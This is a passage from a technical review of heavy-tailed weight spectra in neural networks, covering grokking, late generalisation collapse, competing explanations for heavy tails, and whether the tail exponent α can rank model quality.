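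Truong also disputes Yunis's finding that rank falls at the same time as error on unseen data. In the fully connected networks, effective rank settled 17,000 to 18,000 steps after grokking, about as many steps as the networks had taken to grok. But Truong measures when the rank gets close to its final value, so a sudden drop at grokking followed by a long slow decline would fit both findings.

The architecture also affects the timing. Adding LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales each token's activations, reduced the share of the embedding's rank loss completed by the time of grokking from 87 to 25 per cent, though there were few runs. These shares are measured from the first step, so they include the fading of the random starting weights, which can make a large difference. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, the input matrix had completed 68 per cent of its rank loss by the time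 of grokking when measured from the first step, but only 37 per cent when measured from the plateau after the starting weights had faded.

### Before, during or after

Mehendale and Chopra also used a measure that more closely reflects what the network uses. They deleted the weakest singular directions of a matrix and counted how many directions had to remain to keep the change in outputs within 10 per cent. In the transformer, this count fell from between 27 and 53 directions per matrix to between 9 and 14. Counting the directions needed to preserve accuracy can mislead, because a confident network can tolerate larger changes in its outputs before it makes a mistake. At step 20,000, the fully connected network needed 65 of 128 directions to preserve its accuracy but 122 to preserve its outputs.

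The order of events depends on the measure and on the accuracy that counts as grokking:

| Study | Event | Timing | Accuracy that counts as grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Activation entropy crosses its threshold | 1,020 steps before | 99% |
| Mehendale and Chopra | Output count is halfway down in three of four matrices | 740 to 960 steps before | 95% |
| Mehendale and Chopra | Transformer's effective rank falls fastest | About 900 steps after | 95% |
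| Xu | Gap opens on Dyck and SCAN | Mostly after | 95% |
| Truong | Effective rank settles in fully connected networks | 17,000 to 18,000 steps after | 90% |

The two events that come "before" grokking may still happen while accuracy is rising. For example, the output count was halfway through its fall when accuracy was about 60 per cent. Rank seems to fall during generalisation and keep falling afterwards in the transformers trained on modular arithmetic, but to fall mostly afterwards in the fully connected network. Apart from the eigenvalue difference in Xu's arithmetic runs, none of these results shows a weight spectrum changing well before accuracy begins to rise.

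### A late collapse of generalisation

Training for much longer can undo grokking. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a three-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits for ten million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and then fell to about 50 per cent, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this "anti-grokking". The 2026 version of the work, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, adds a small transformer trained on modular addition:

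| Measure | Before grokking | At peak accuracy | During the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: mean α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Addition: mean α | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |
| Addition: test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Addition: large eigenvalues left after shuffling, per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

In the digit network, α fell before the collapse and kept falling during it. In the addition network, α rose during the collapse and returned almost to its value before grokking, so α alone could not distinguish a network that had yet to generalise from one that had stopped. The 2026 paper itself warns that α may be unreliable at this stage, because the spectra were so irregular. (It also describes accuracy as falling to chance, but chance would be 10 per cent for digits and under 1 per cent for addition.)

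It is doubtful that α gives advance warning even in the digit network. The 2025 paper reports that α drops below 2 before accuracy falls. The 2026 paper reports in one passage that α drops just after accuracy falls, but still calls α an early warning in another. The 2026 paper now treats α as a secondary signal and relies mainly on the large eigenvalues that remain after shuffling.

The two signals are not independent, since a few very large weights can produce large eigenvalues both before and after shuffling. If a tail of 50 eigenvalues gives α = 2.5, adding seven more, each a thousand times the cut-off, would lower α to 1.7 even with the original 50 unchanged. The first layer's α of 0.9 during the collapse is also odd, because the usual maximum-likelihood formula always gives a value above 1. The fit must have used a different form, such as a tail with an upper limit.

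A small amount of weight decay largely prevented the collapse in the digit network. Accuracy fell slightly and then held steady, with α near 2, although a few large eigenvalues remained after shuffling.

### From small tasks to large models

Some of the rank loss in these experiments is specific to the task. Mehendale and Chopra's transformer represents numbers as waves with about four frequencies. Each frequency needs two directions, or about eight in total, which explains the low final rank. Language has no comparably small exact solution, so there is little reason to expect the same fall in rank in a language model.

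The training conditions differ too. At Mehendale and Chopra's settings, weight decay halves the weight along an unused direction in about 700 steps, compared with about 11,600 at the peak learning rate in Yunis's language model. The small networks also train on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, whereas a language model usually trains on most of its text only a few times, which makes memorising and generalising much harder to separate in the language model.

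Xu examined two language models, with 51 million and 124 million parameters, again using the matrix of weight changes. In the smaller model, changes in the loss on unseen text preceded changes in the gap by about five measurement windows. In the larger one, the two changes were most strongly correlated with no delay. Neither result suggests that the gap could predict an improvement.

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* also applies its measures to gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models from OpenAI. Unusually many of their layers have α below 2, and the paper suggests that this may harm performance in unpredictable ways. It reports no performance tests or earlier checkpoints for either model, so it gives no evidence that either has lost an ability.

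## What makes a weight spectrum heavy-tailed

Researchers have proposed four main causes of heavy-tailed weight spectra: the randomness of mini-batches, large training steps, the statistics of the data, and structure in the weight matrices. The batch-size experiment can't separate the first two, because small batches make the gradients noisier and also move the weights more. Heavy tails still appeared in other experiments that removed mini-batch noise or used data without power laws, so neither mini-batch noise nor power-law data is necessary, though both may contribute.

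### Gradient noise

Mini-batch noise doesn't only add random amounts to the weights. It also multiplies them by random factors. Take a model with a single weight x, which predicts a target y from an input a as ax. A gradient step of size η on the squared error (halved, for convenience) gives

x_new = (1 − ηa²) · x + ηay

The input changes from step to step, so the factor 1 − ηa² is random. Multiplying by this factor usually shrinks the weight, but an unusually large input can make the factor's absolute value greater than 1, and several such inputs in a row can make the weight very large.

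Harry Kesten showed in 1973 that the distribution of processes of this kind converges to one with a power-law tail. Suppose that at each step a weight halves with probability 4/5 or doubles with probability 1/5, and then gains a small random amount. The probability that its size exceeds t falls roughly as t^(−2). In general, the tail index μ is the positive number for which the average of |factor|^μ equals 1, where the factor is what multiplies the weight at each step. In this example μ is 2, because (4/5) · (1/2)² + (1/5) · 2² = 1. If the weight instead doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3, μ is 1 and the tail is heavier.

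Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020) worked this out in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* for linear regression with many weights, where a random matrix replaces the random factor. They assume a constant step size and use each training example only once. They prove that, for Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction, the tails get heavier with larger steps, smaller batches or a more sharply curved loss. In the one-weight model with inputs of variance one and batches of b examples, the variance of the weight becomes infinite at a step size of η = 2b/(b + 2), which is 0.67 for single examples and 1.67 for batches of ten. Without noise, gradient descent would be stable up to η = 2.

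In *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020) extended the argument to non-linear models and other optimisers, including Adam. The tail index depends on the random multiplier, so light-tailed data can produce heavy-tailed weights. But if the multiplier never exceeds 1 in size and the added amounts have light tails, the weights have light tails too. In linear regression, keeping the multiplier within this limit requires small steps and inputs with a limited range, such as pixel values, so the theory doesn't imply that every network trained on images has heavy-tailed weights.

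The prediction about batch size matches what Martin and Mahoney saw in MiniAlexNet, but the step from weights to eigenvalues is disputed. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues take the heavy-tailed spectra of trained layers as a sign that the weights are heavy-tailed too. *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) makes the connection in the other direction, from multiplicative updates to power-law weights and then to power-law spectra. Hodgkinson and colleagues object that the eigenvalues of modern networks are heavy-tailed while the individual entries are not. Martin and Hinrichs's finding that a Laplace distribution fits the weights supports this objection, because individual entries from such a distribution are far too small to produce large eigenvalues.

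This rules out one way that noise could produce heavy-tailed spectra, but perhaps not all of them. Kesten's result describes how a single weight varies over a long run or between runs, not the histogram of all the weights in one matrix. In Hodgkinson and Mahoney's linear model, the same random matrix multiplies every row of the weight matrix at a given step, so a burst of growth can stretch all the rows along the same input direction at once. This would produce a large eigenvalue without any large entries. The signal of strength 150 in the 1000 by 250 matrix has a similar effect, changing each entry by only 0.3 but producing an eigenvalue of 23.8.

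Nobody seems to have turned this into a theory of the whole spectrum. Hodgkinson and colleagues describe a version of Kesten's process for eigenvalues as an open problem, and say that the mechanism, as studied so far, seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic. The existing theory also describes where the weights settle at a fixed step size, so it is a poor guide to tails that appear within the first few steps.

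### Large steps without noise

Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, removed mini-batch noise by computing every gradient from the full training set. Their student network had 1,000 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,500 neurons and a single output, and it was trained on 2,000 examples with independent Gaussian inputs. A teacher generated each label by projecting the input onto one fixed direction, applying a smooth non-linear function and adding noise. The researchers first trained only the 1,500 by 1,000 hidden matrix, with the output weights fixed at random values, and then fitted the output weights on fresh data.

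After one step of gradient descent, a spike appeared at a learning rate of about 2,000, while full-batch Adam needed only 0.1. Gradient descent needs such a large rate because the network's scaling makes the gradient tiny. By a rough calculation, the gradient's largest singular value is about 0.02. The BBP threshold for a matrix of this size is 1,500,000^(1/4), or about 35, so the learning rate has to be nearly 2,000 before the spike can emerge.

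Adam needs a much smaller learning rate because it divides each entry of the gradient by its own size. On the first step only the signs remain, so every weight moves by the same amount. The gradient is close to an outer product, and the signs of an outer product form another outer product, so the first Adam step adds a plus-and-minus pattern like those in the earlier examples. Kothapalli and colleagues prove that the pattern's strength grows as √(hd), where h is the number of neurons and d the number of inputs.

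If each weight moves by η, the strength is η · √1,500,000, or 1,225η, which passes 35 at η = 0.029. Their formula omits Adam's usual correction for the first steps, so each weight moves by 3.2η and the threshold falls to 0.009. More generally, a learning rate of order 1/√h makes the update's largest singular value comparable to that of the starting matrix. At a rate of order 1, each weight changes by about as much as its starting value.

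These rates apply to starting weights of variance one. With variance 1/d, which is closer to ordinary practice, the two scales become 1/√(hd) and 1/√d, or about 0.0008 and 0.03 for this network, up to constant factors. Adam's usual default learning rate of 0.001 is therefore near the scale at which a single step can produce a spike, but well below the scale at which it would substantially change the whole matrix.

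Heavy tails took more than one step, and the number depended strongly on the learning rate:

| Adam learning rate | After one step | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | No spike | Absent at 10,000 steps, present at a million |
| 0.1 | Spike | Present at 10,000 steps |
| 0.2 | Spike | Begins around step 50 |
| 1 | Spike | Present at 10 steps |

At a rate of 0.2, the bulk had begun to decay by step 5 and had decayed further by step 10. This single run therefore passed through bulk+spikes, bulk-decay and a heavy tail in that order, which the batch-size experiment could not show. At a rate of 0.01, a tail eventually formed without a spike after the first step, so such a spike is not essential.

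Kothapalli and colleagues compared the singular vectors of the weight matrix with those of each update to see how the spike spreads. The leading vectors nearly coincided after one large step, but after ten steps the overlap was spread over many pairs of vectors. In a run of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 2,000, the largest eigenvalue fell about tenfold between steps 5 and 6, and the largest overlap fell with it. They interpret this as the spike diffusing into the bulk.

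Their theory covers only the first step, so the diffusion is something they observed rather than derived. Part of it does follow from linear algebra, because adding a matrix of rank k can push at most k singular values above the old maximum. Ten rank-one updates could therefore produce at most ten spikes, and a tail with many more eigenvalues beyond the old edge requires later updates with many directions. Adam may produce such updates easily, because rescaling each entry separately can turn a gradient with a few directions of comparable size into an update with many.

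Plain gradient descent can produce heavy tails too. When Kothapalli and colleagues rescaled the weights to a fixed total size after every step, only ten steps gave a tail exponent of 1.58 with gradient descent and 1.59 with Adam. They follow Martin and Mahoney in counting exponents below 2 as very heavy-tailed, so both spectra qualify. They also found heavy tails after ten full-batch Adam steps in selected layers of two ordinary image networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. These results are good evidence that heavy tails do not require mini-batch noise, but weaker evidence about what causes them in large networks, which usually take far more steps of far smaller relative size.

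### An unchanged bulk, a spike or a tail

Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, trained a network of the same size on similar data, but they trained both layers and continued until the network had fitted its examples. Four combinations of optimiser and learning rate, from the same starting weights, gave three kinds of spectrum:

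| Optimiser | Learning rate | Final spectrum | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5 | Unchanged bulk | 0.364 |
| Mini-batch gradient descent | 0.1 | Unchanged bulk | 0.369 |
| Mini-batch gradient descent | 22 | Bulk with a spike | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | Heavy tail | 0.211 |

The benchmark was a linear approximation to the network around its starting weights, which had a test error of 0.319. The two networks with an unchanged bulk did worse than the benchmark, and the other two did better. The spike also lined up with the teacher's direction. With mini-batch gradient descent, the spike emerged only above a threshold learning rate, much as in the BBP transition. That threshold is far below 2,000 because the effects of many steps added up.

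Wang and colleagues prove that the bulk stays the same throughout full-batch gradient descent if the network is sufficiently wide, the learning rate is bounded and the output weights are fixed. Under these conditions, the total change to the hidden matrix has a Frobenius norm of at most a constant times √d. The starting matrix has a norm of about √(hd), so the change's share of the squared weights shrinks in proportion to 1/h. The change is too small to move most of the eigenvalues but large enough to produce a few spikes, because a spike in a matrix of this shape needs a strength of only about √d.

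The run in the third row of the table doesn't fit the gradient-noise explanation well. It combined mini-batch noise with a large learning rate, yet ended with a spike and no heavy tail. Adam and AdaGrad, which both rescale each weight's updates separately, did produce a heavy tail. This rescaling seems to make heavy tails easier to produce, but Kothapalli and colleagues' results for plain gradient descent show that it isn't essential. The four runs differ in several ways at once, so they can't show how much each difference matters.

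When the teacher used five directions instead of one, Adam again produced a heavy tail. The eigenvectors of the 100 largest eigenvalues aligned with the teacher's directions much better than they did after ordinary gradient descent, so in that case at least, the tail contained what the network had learned. But Wang and colleagues also describe a network whose weights developed a heavy tail during mini-batch training and which predicted unseen data worse than a constant guess would have. Large steps can evidently produce a heavy tail whether or not its directions are useful.

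### Power laws in the data

Natural images also have power laws. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, describe photographs that Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek took in a New Jersey state park, mostly of trees, rocks and a stream. The power at spatial frequency k, which measures how much of the contrast comes from detail at that scale, fell roughly as 1/k², and the photographs had much the same statistics at every scale. Batterman and Woodward argue that networks generalise well because they exploit this kind of structure, and they connect it to how the weights change during training.

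A power law in frequency implies one in the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* cites a theorem by Gábor Szegő that the eigenvalues approximately follow a large signal's power spectrum if its statistics are the same everywhere. In a two-dimensional image, the number of frequencies below k grows as k², while the power at k falls as 1/k². The r-th largest eigenvalue is therefore proportional to 1/r, which corresponds to a tail exponent α of 2.

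Trained layers often have exponents not far above that, so it is tempting to conclude that they copy the data. Hodgkinson and colleagues give a condition under which this would happen. Suppose a trained matrix has the form

M = Σ^(1/2) M₀ Σ^(1/2)

where Σ is a covariance matrix with a power-law tail and M₀ is what the network would have learned from data without correlations. If the tail of M₀ is light enough, M has the same exponent as Σ. They call this "power-law in, power-law out".

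Different architectures trained on the same data can have different exponents. Among the ImageNet networks in Martin and Mahoney's survey, the first dense layers of the VGG networks had much lower exponents than the final layers of the larger ResNets. This is a fair objection to the simplest version of the hypothesis, that the data alone determine the exponent. It is less damaging to a more careful version, because the inputs to these layers are not images but features whose covariance depends on all the earlier layers. A fairer comparison would use first layers of the same shape in different architectures.

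A stronger argument is that heavy tails also appear when the data has no such power law. Kothapalli et al. and Wang et al. both found heavy-tailed weights using inputs with equal variance in every direction. Meng and Yao found them with artificial data in which each class was a round Gaussian cloud, so the inputs had no long-range correlations apart from those created by the positions of a few class centres. Power laws in the inputs may make a weight spectrum heavier-tailed, but they can't be the only source of heavy tails.

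### Difficult tasks

The important factor in Meng and Yao's data was how much the classes overlapped, which depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. With two classes, the best possible classifier mislabels about 0.135 per cent of examples at a ratio of 6 and 16 per cent at a ratio of 2.

They tested two fully connected networks, one deep and narrow and the other shallower and wider, with two, five or eight classes and 7,500 training examples per class. They arranged the class centres either by shuffling the high and low values of a fixed list or by spacing the centres equally. In every setting, tails were heavier when the signal-to-noise ratio was lower. More classes also made heavy tails more likely, which fits Lauditi and colleagues' suspicion that the number of outputs helps reshape the bulk.

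The spikes depended more directly on the classes. When eight classes overlapped heavily, all the spikes were hidden in the bulk. As the classes moved apart, seven spikes emerged and stayed outside the bulk, while an eighth moved in and out. Seven directions are enough to describe the differences between eight class centres, so on easy data the final spectrum is an MP bulk with roughly one spike for each learned distinction between classes.

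A plausible reason for the heavy tails on hard data is that training always has errors left to correct. On an easy task, a few directions separate the classes and the gradients soon become small. On a noisy task, the network can reduce its training loss further only by fitting individual examples, and each example pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. Meng and Yao describe the result as "excessive information extraction". They distinguish this from what happens on a task that is hard because it has many real features, where a heavy tail can accompany useful learning.

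If this reading is right, difficulty works through large steps, by affecting how long the updates stay large and how many directions they cover. Meng and Yao kept the learning rate and the number of epochs fixed but didn't compare networks that had moved equally far from their starting weights, so their experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of large steps.

### Structure and eigenvalue repulsion

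Hodgkinson and colleagues take a different approach. They don't follow individual training steps. They ask what distribution of matrices training should produce, and they start from a model called entropic regularisation, in which the optimiser chooses a probability distribution q over networks instead of a single network. The chosen distribution minimises

average loss under q + τ · KL(q‖π)

where π is the distribution of untrained networks and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from π. The temperature τ sets the price of moving. The solution multiplies the starting probability of each network by e^(−loss/τ). For two networks that are equally likely at the start and have losses of 0 and 1, the better one gets a probability of 73 per cent at τ = 1 and 99.3 per cent at τ = 0.2. Lowering τ therefore stands in for training longer.

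They apply this separately to a network's last layer and to the features that feed it. Let M be the matrix whose entries measure how similar the features of each pair of training examples are. After training, its probability is

q(M) ∝ (det M)^(−a) · exp(−b · tr(ΣM⁻¹)) · π(M)

with positive constants a and b. The determinant term favours matrices with small eigenvalues. The exponential term opposes it by penalising small eigenvalues in the directions that the labels need. In this derivation Σ comes from the labels, not the images, so it is not quite the covariance matrix that the data explanation has in mind.

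The heavy tail comes from the effect of the last term, π(M), on eigenvalue repulsion. The eigenvalues of a symmetric 2 by 2 matrix with rows (p, q) and (q, r) differ by √((p − r)² + 4q²), so they are equal only if p = r and q = 0. Meeting both conditions is much rarer than meeting one, which makes small gaps unlikely. If the matrix has to be diagonal, q is always zero and the eigenvalues are p and r, so a small gap requires only that p be close to r.

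Structure in a matrix thus weakens repulsion. Hodgkinson and colleagues describe its strength with one number, κ. In the joint probability of n eigenvalues, every pair contributes a factor

|λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/n)

An ordinary symmetric random matrix has an exponent of 1, so κ equals n. For more structured matrices, they looked for the κ that gives the closest match. Their formulas give these values for a 1000 by 1000 matrix divided into 10 by 10 blocks:

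| Structure of the matrix | κ |
|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0 |
| Blocks on the diagonal only, all with the same eigenvectors | About 0.1 |
| Blocks on the diagonal only, otherwise unrestricted | About 9 |
| Eigenvectors built from a 100 by 100 and a 10 by 10 matrix | About 10 |
| Any symmetric matrix | 1,000 |

Strong repulsion holds the eigenvalues in a rigid arrangement with a sharp edge. When the repulsion is weak, each eigenvalue behaves almost like an independent draw, and some land far out in the tail. The resulting high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur (HTMP) family approaches the MP law as κ goes to infinity and has heavier tails as κ falls towards zero. ("High temperature" refers to the weak repulsion, not to τ.) The matrix entries need not be heavy-tailed, so this explanation avoids the objection to Kesten's mechanism.

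For feature matrices, the theory predicts a true power law with

α = 1 + (κ/2) · (1/γ − 1)

where γ, between 0 and 1, plays the role of an aspect ratio. With γ = 0.5, a κ of 4 gives α = 3 and a κ of 2 gives α = 2. For weight matrices, it predicts a truncated power law instead. The evidence on that is mixed. In Thamm and colleagues' tests, a truncated power law fitted significantly better than a plain one in only two of eight layers.

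### Fitting the five phases

To test the family, Hodgkinson and colleagues trained MiniAlexNet at several batch sizes until the training loss fell below 0.01, and compared the spectra of a dense layer with HTMP curves. The curves fitted well. κ was infinite for the spectra that still had an MP bulk, and 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001 for the heavier-tailed ones. The HTMP curve does not include spikes, so in the model they come from Σ.

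The first three phases all have an MP bulk and differ only in their spikes. κ is infinite for all three, so it can't be used to distinguish them. It becomes useful only when the bulk itself changes shape. It then replaces two awkward visual judgements with one continuous number, which suits spectra that blend into each other.

The good fit doesn't show that weak repulsion caused the tails. Hodgkinson and colleagues chose κ to match each histogram, and the family runs from no tail to a very heavy one, so heavier spectra were bound to get smaller values of κ. In their theory, correlated data and a lower temperature can also produce tails, and a histogram alone can't show which of the three did. The architecture and the images were also the same in every run, so if the matrices did become more structured at small batch sizes, the cause must lie in the training, which leads back to noise and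 step size.

The gaps between eigenvalues provide a more direct test, and the result is discouraging. With κ = 1.9 and 4,096 eigenvalues, the repulsion exponent for each pair is about 0.0005, compared with 1 for an ordinary random matrix. Repulsion this weak should leave very short gaps about as common as among independently scattered values. But Thamm and colleagues found that the gaps in trained layers closely followed the Wigner surmise, under which very short gaps are rare.

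Hodgkinson and colleagues offer the formula as an approximation to the overall density, so it may describe the histogram correctly but get the gaps wrong. In that case κ, much like α, is a useful index of how heavy-tailed a spectrum is, but it doesn't measure repulsion in these layers. They also call it premature to link κ precisely to how well a model generalises.

### Separating the explanations

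Most of these explanations are compatible. Large steps, noisy gradients and difficult data can make the updates larger or more varied, and correlated inputs can make some directions grow faster than others. Any of these could give a matrix the kind of structure that Hodgkinson and colleagues describe. But results from the networks studied so far contradict the stronger claims that heavy-tailed spectra come from heavy-tailed entries and that the exponent depends only on the data.

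To find out how much each cause contributes, one could train the same image network under several conditions, always to the same training loss, and compare the tails with those of shuffled copies. Taken alone, the three explanations based on training and data would predict the following:

| Change to the training | Gradient noise | Large steps | Power laws in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batches | Tail disappears | Tail remains | Tail remains |
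| Full batches, with Gaussian noise added independently of the weights | Tail stays absent | Tail remains | Tail remains |
| Much smaller steps | Tail weakens | Tail weakens or takes far longer to form | Tail remains |
| Images rescaled to equal variance in every direction | Tail remains | Tail remains | Tail weakens, most clearly in the first layer |

The second row separates noise that multiplies the weights from noise that only adds to them. In the last row, rescaling the images also changes the curvature of the loss, and therefore the effective step size, so the learning rate would have to change to compensate. To test the structural explanation, one would first estimate κ from the gaps or the eigenvectors, then check whether that estimate predicts the histogram.

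Kothapalli and colleagues have in effect run the experiment in the first row at large learning rates, and the heavy tails remained. The important open question is whether they also remain at the smaller learning rates and over the longer runs that are normal for large networks. Full-batch training takes a great deal of compute at that scale, but gradually increasing the batch size while holding the learning rate and number of steps fixed would give much of the same information.

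## Whether spectral shape predicts model quality

If heavy-tailed spectra predict model quality, anyone could download a network, compute its tail exponent α and judge the network without any data. The argument is that training writes correlations into the weights, which show up as a heavy tail in the spectrum, and that a heavier tail, up to some limit, means a better-regularised network. On this argument, α can rank models by quality.

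### The premises

The safest premise is that training creates correlations among the weights. When Martin and Hinrichs shuffled the weights of a heavy-tailed layer, its spectrum became an ordinary MP bulk. But α does not reflect any learning too weak to move an eigenvalue, as in the almost perfectly MP layer that Thamm and colleagues studied.

Correlations don't always produce a heavy tail, since Meng and Yao's digit networks performed very well with light tails. Whether the long tails are true power laws matters less for ranking models.

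The premise that a heavier tail means better regularisation is much weaker. Training MiniAlexNet with small batches produced both heavier tails and better accuracy, but Meng and Yao, and Wang and colleagues, also found heavy tails in networks that overfitted or did badly on unseen data. The qualifier "up to some limit" allows for such cases, but it also makes the claim hard to refute unless someone fixes the limit in advance.

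Even if all this held within one network, ranking different networks would require α to be comparable across them, and the shape of a matrix alone can change its value. But α might also rank models well for reasons unrelated to the argument. Direct tests of how well α ranks models therefore matter more than whether the premises hold.

### Average α and weighted α

A ranking needs one number per network, and a network has many layers. The simplest choice is the average over its L layers:

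average α = (1/L) · Σ αₗ

The more widely tested choice weights each exponent by the logarithm of the layer's largest eigenvalue:

α̂ = (1/L) · Σ αₗ · log λ_max,ₗ

Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW, without the division by N, and the logarithm is to base 10. A smaller value of either measure is supposed to mean a better network. If a network has two layers, one with α = 2 and λ_max = 100 and the other with α = 4 and λ_max = 10, the average α is 3 and α̂ is (2 · 2 + 4 · 1)/2 = 4.

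Average α depends only on the shape of the spectra, but α̂ also depends on their scale, which can change without affecting what the network computes. In a ReLU network, for example, dividing a layer's weights and biases by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output the same. Doing this to the two layers above lowers the first logarithm from 2 to 0 and raises the second from 1 to 3, so α̂ rises from 4 to 6. If α̂ works in practice, it must be because ordinary training keeps the scales of different networks roughly comparable.

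### The early tests on public models

The first large test is now mostly of historical interest. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, examined hundreds of public image and language models, none of which they had trained themselves. They compared spectral measures with the accuracies that the models' publishers had reported. The table gives the size of Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models. The first two measures are averages of logarithms over the layers:

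| Series of image models | Models | Sum of eigenvalues | Largest eigenvalue | α̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These correlations are impressive but provide little evidence about shape, because α̂ outperforms the largest eigenvalue, which measures scale alone, only in the ResNet-1K series. Martin and colleagues say that average α tracks quality less well across such a series as depth changes. They recommend it instead for distinguishing well-trained models from poorly trained ones, such as those trained on too little data, where measures of scale can mislead.

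The test also lacks an obvious baseline, the number of layers. The five ResNets become more accurate as depth increases from 18 layers to 152, so depth also ranks them perfectly. A spectral measure is useful only if it adds information that the architecture doesn't already provide.

*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) reports that predictors using only simple statistics of the weights explained more than 98 per cent of the variation in accuracy among convolutional networks. The comparison with α slightly favours these predictors, because they were trained on networks of known accuracy and α requires no such training. Still, their success shows that a correlation between weights and accuracy is not enough to support a theory about heavy tails in particular.

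Many earlier studies tried to rank models by their generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance. Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* that this isn't enough for choosing a language model, because a model with a smaller gap can have a higher test error. For example, a model with a training error of 20 per cent and a gap of 2 points would have a test error of 22 per cent, while one with a training error of 10 per cent and a gap of 6 points would have a test error of 16 per cent. This matters less for image networks that fit their training data perfectly, because the gap then equals the test error.

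Hodgkinson and colleagues cite this work as evidence that spectral exponents are unusually good indicators of quality in language models. However, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* that the relation between the overall size of the weights and quality in Yang and colleagues' language models was the opposite of that in the earlier image models. A measure that combines shape and scale, as α̂ does, could therefore mean different things in different kinds of network.

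### Simpson's paradox

A contest on predicting generalisation provided a more informative test, because its networks varied in depth and training settings separately. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) analysed networks from two tasks. One task had 96 networks similar to VGG, trained on CIFAR-10, and the other had 54 networks trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Networks in the same subgroup had the same depth and differed only in settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay.

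Within every subgroup, better networks had a smaller average α, as the heavy-tail argument predicts. But across all the house-number networks together, better networks had a larger average α. The largest eigenvalue tended to rise with quality within subgroups, although some of these trends were poor fits, and to fall with quality across all the house-number networks. Both reversals are examples of Simpson's paradox.

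Six invented networks show how it can happen. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the layers of a network have the same spectrum:

| Network | Test accuracy | α | log λ_max | α̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow A | 90% | 3.0 | 1.60 | 4.80 |
| Shallow B | 91% | 2.8 | 1.65 | 4.62 |
| Shallow C | 92% | 2.6 | 1.70 | 4.42 |
| Deep D | 94% | 4.0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Deep E | 95% | 3.7 | 1.05 | 3.89 |
| Deep F | 96% | 3.4 | 1.10 | 3.74 |

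Among the shallow networks, and among the deep ones, a smaller α always goes with higher accuracy. But the deep networks have both higher accuracy and larger α, so the rank correlation between α and accuracy across all six networks is positive, at 0.54. The rank correlation between log λ_max and accuracy is +1 within each group and −0.54 overall.

Here α̂ ranks all six networks correctly. Martin and Mahoney explain its success in roughly these terms, with the scale accounting for differences in depth and the shape accounting for differences in training. But the correct ranking depends on the particular numbers. If log λ_max for network C were 1.90, its α̂ would be 4.94, and the best of the shallow networks would be ranked worst of all six.

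The paradox is less of an obstacle for someone choosing between downloaded models, who can see each network's depth from its weights and compare α only among networks with the same architecture. The contest data support this use, but they are not a fully independent test, because Martin and Mahoney introduced average α as a quality measure after a preliminary look at the same data.

Results from mixed architectures are still hard to interpret. In their privacy study, Preen and Smith varied width, depth and training settings together. One of their measures was the log α-norm, log Σ λᵢ^α, which is closely related to α̂. Its rank correlation with test accuracy was −0.22 on CIFAR-10, too weak to distinguish from chance, and +0.44 on the numerical records.

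### Is α = 2 the ideal?

Martin and Hinrichs propose that α = 2 is ideal for a layer and that lower values signal overfitting. Their theory, SETOL, treats each trained layer separately as a teacher and averages over all student matrices whose spectra have the same form. It defines the layer's quality as the average overlap between student and teacher. Under the theory's approximations, one can calculate this quality from the eigenvalues in the tail. The theory is semi-empirical because it uses the real layer's measured spectrum as an input.

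The value 2 doesn't come out of this calculation. Martin and Hinrichs say that SETOL itself doesn't require it, and that it comes from observing good networks. What the theory requires is a different condition, that the tail eigenvalues multiply to 1:

Σ ln λᵢ = 0

For example, the eigenvalues 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 satisfy the condition because their product is 1, but the top three do not, because their product is 8. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on where the tail starts. Unlike α, it also depends on the scale of the matrix. Doubling every weight quadruples every eigenvalue, which raises the product of the five from 1 to 1,024. So agreement between the two conditions is informative only if the scale is set by the same rule in every layer.

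Martin and Hinrichs tested the idea on a small three-layer network and checked it against public models, including VGG, ResNet, Llama and Falcon. They report that the two conditions converge as α approaches 2, and that accuracy in the small network begins to fall beyond that point. Very small batches or large learning rates gave a small α and worse performance. When they reduced the number of trainable parameters so that one layer had to do most of the learning, that layer developed a very heavy tail.

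This is decent evidence that α near 2 marks a boundary in that network, but much weaker evidence that 2 is a universal constant. In Prakash and Martin's modular-addition network, for instance, α rose to almost 4 when generalisation collapsed. The evidence from large language models is also indirect. All the layers of Falcon-40B had exponents between 2 and 6, while Llama-65B had many above 6 and a few below 2. Martin and Hinrichs suggest that Llama's overfitted layers were compensating for underfitted ones, but they tested this on the small network, not on Llama.

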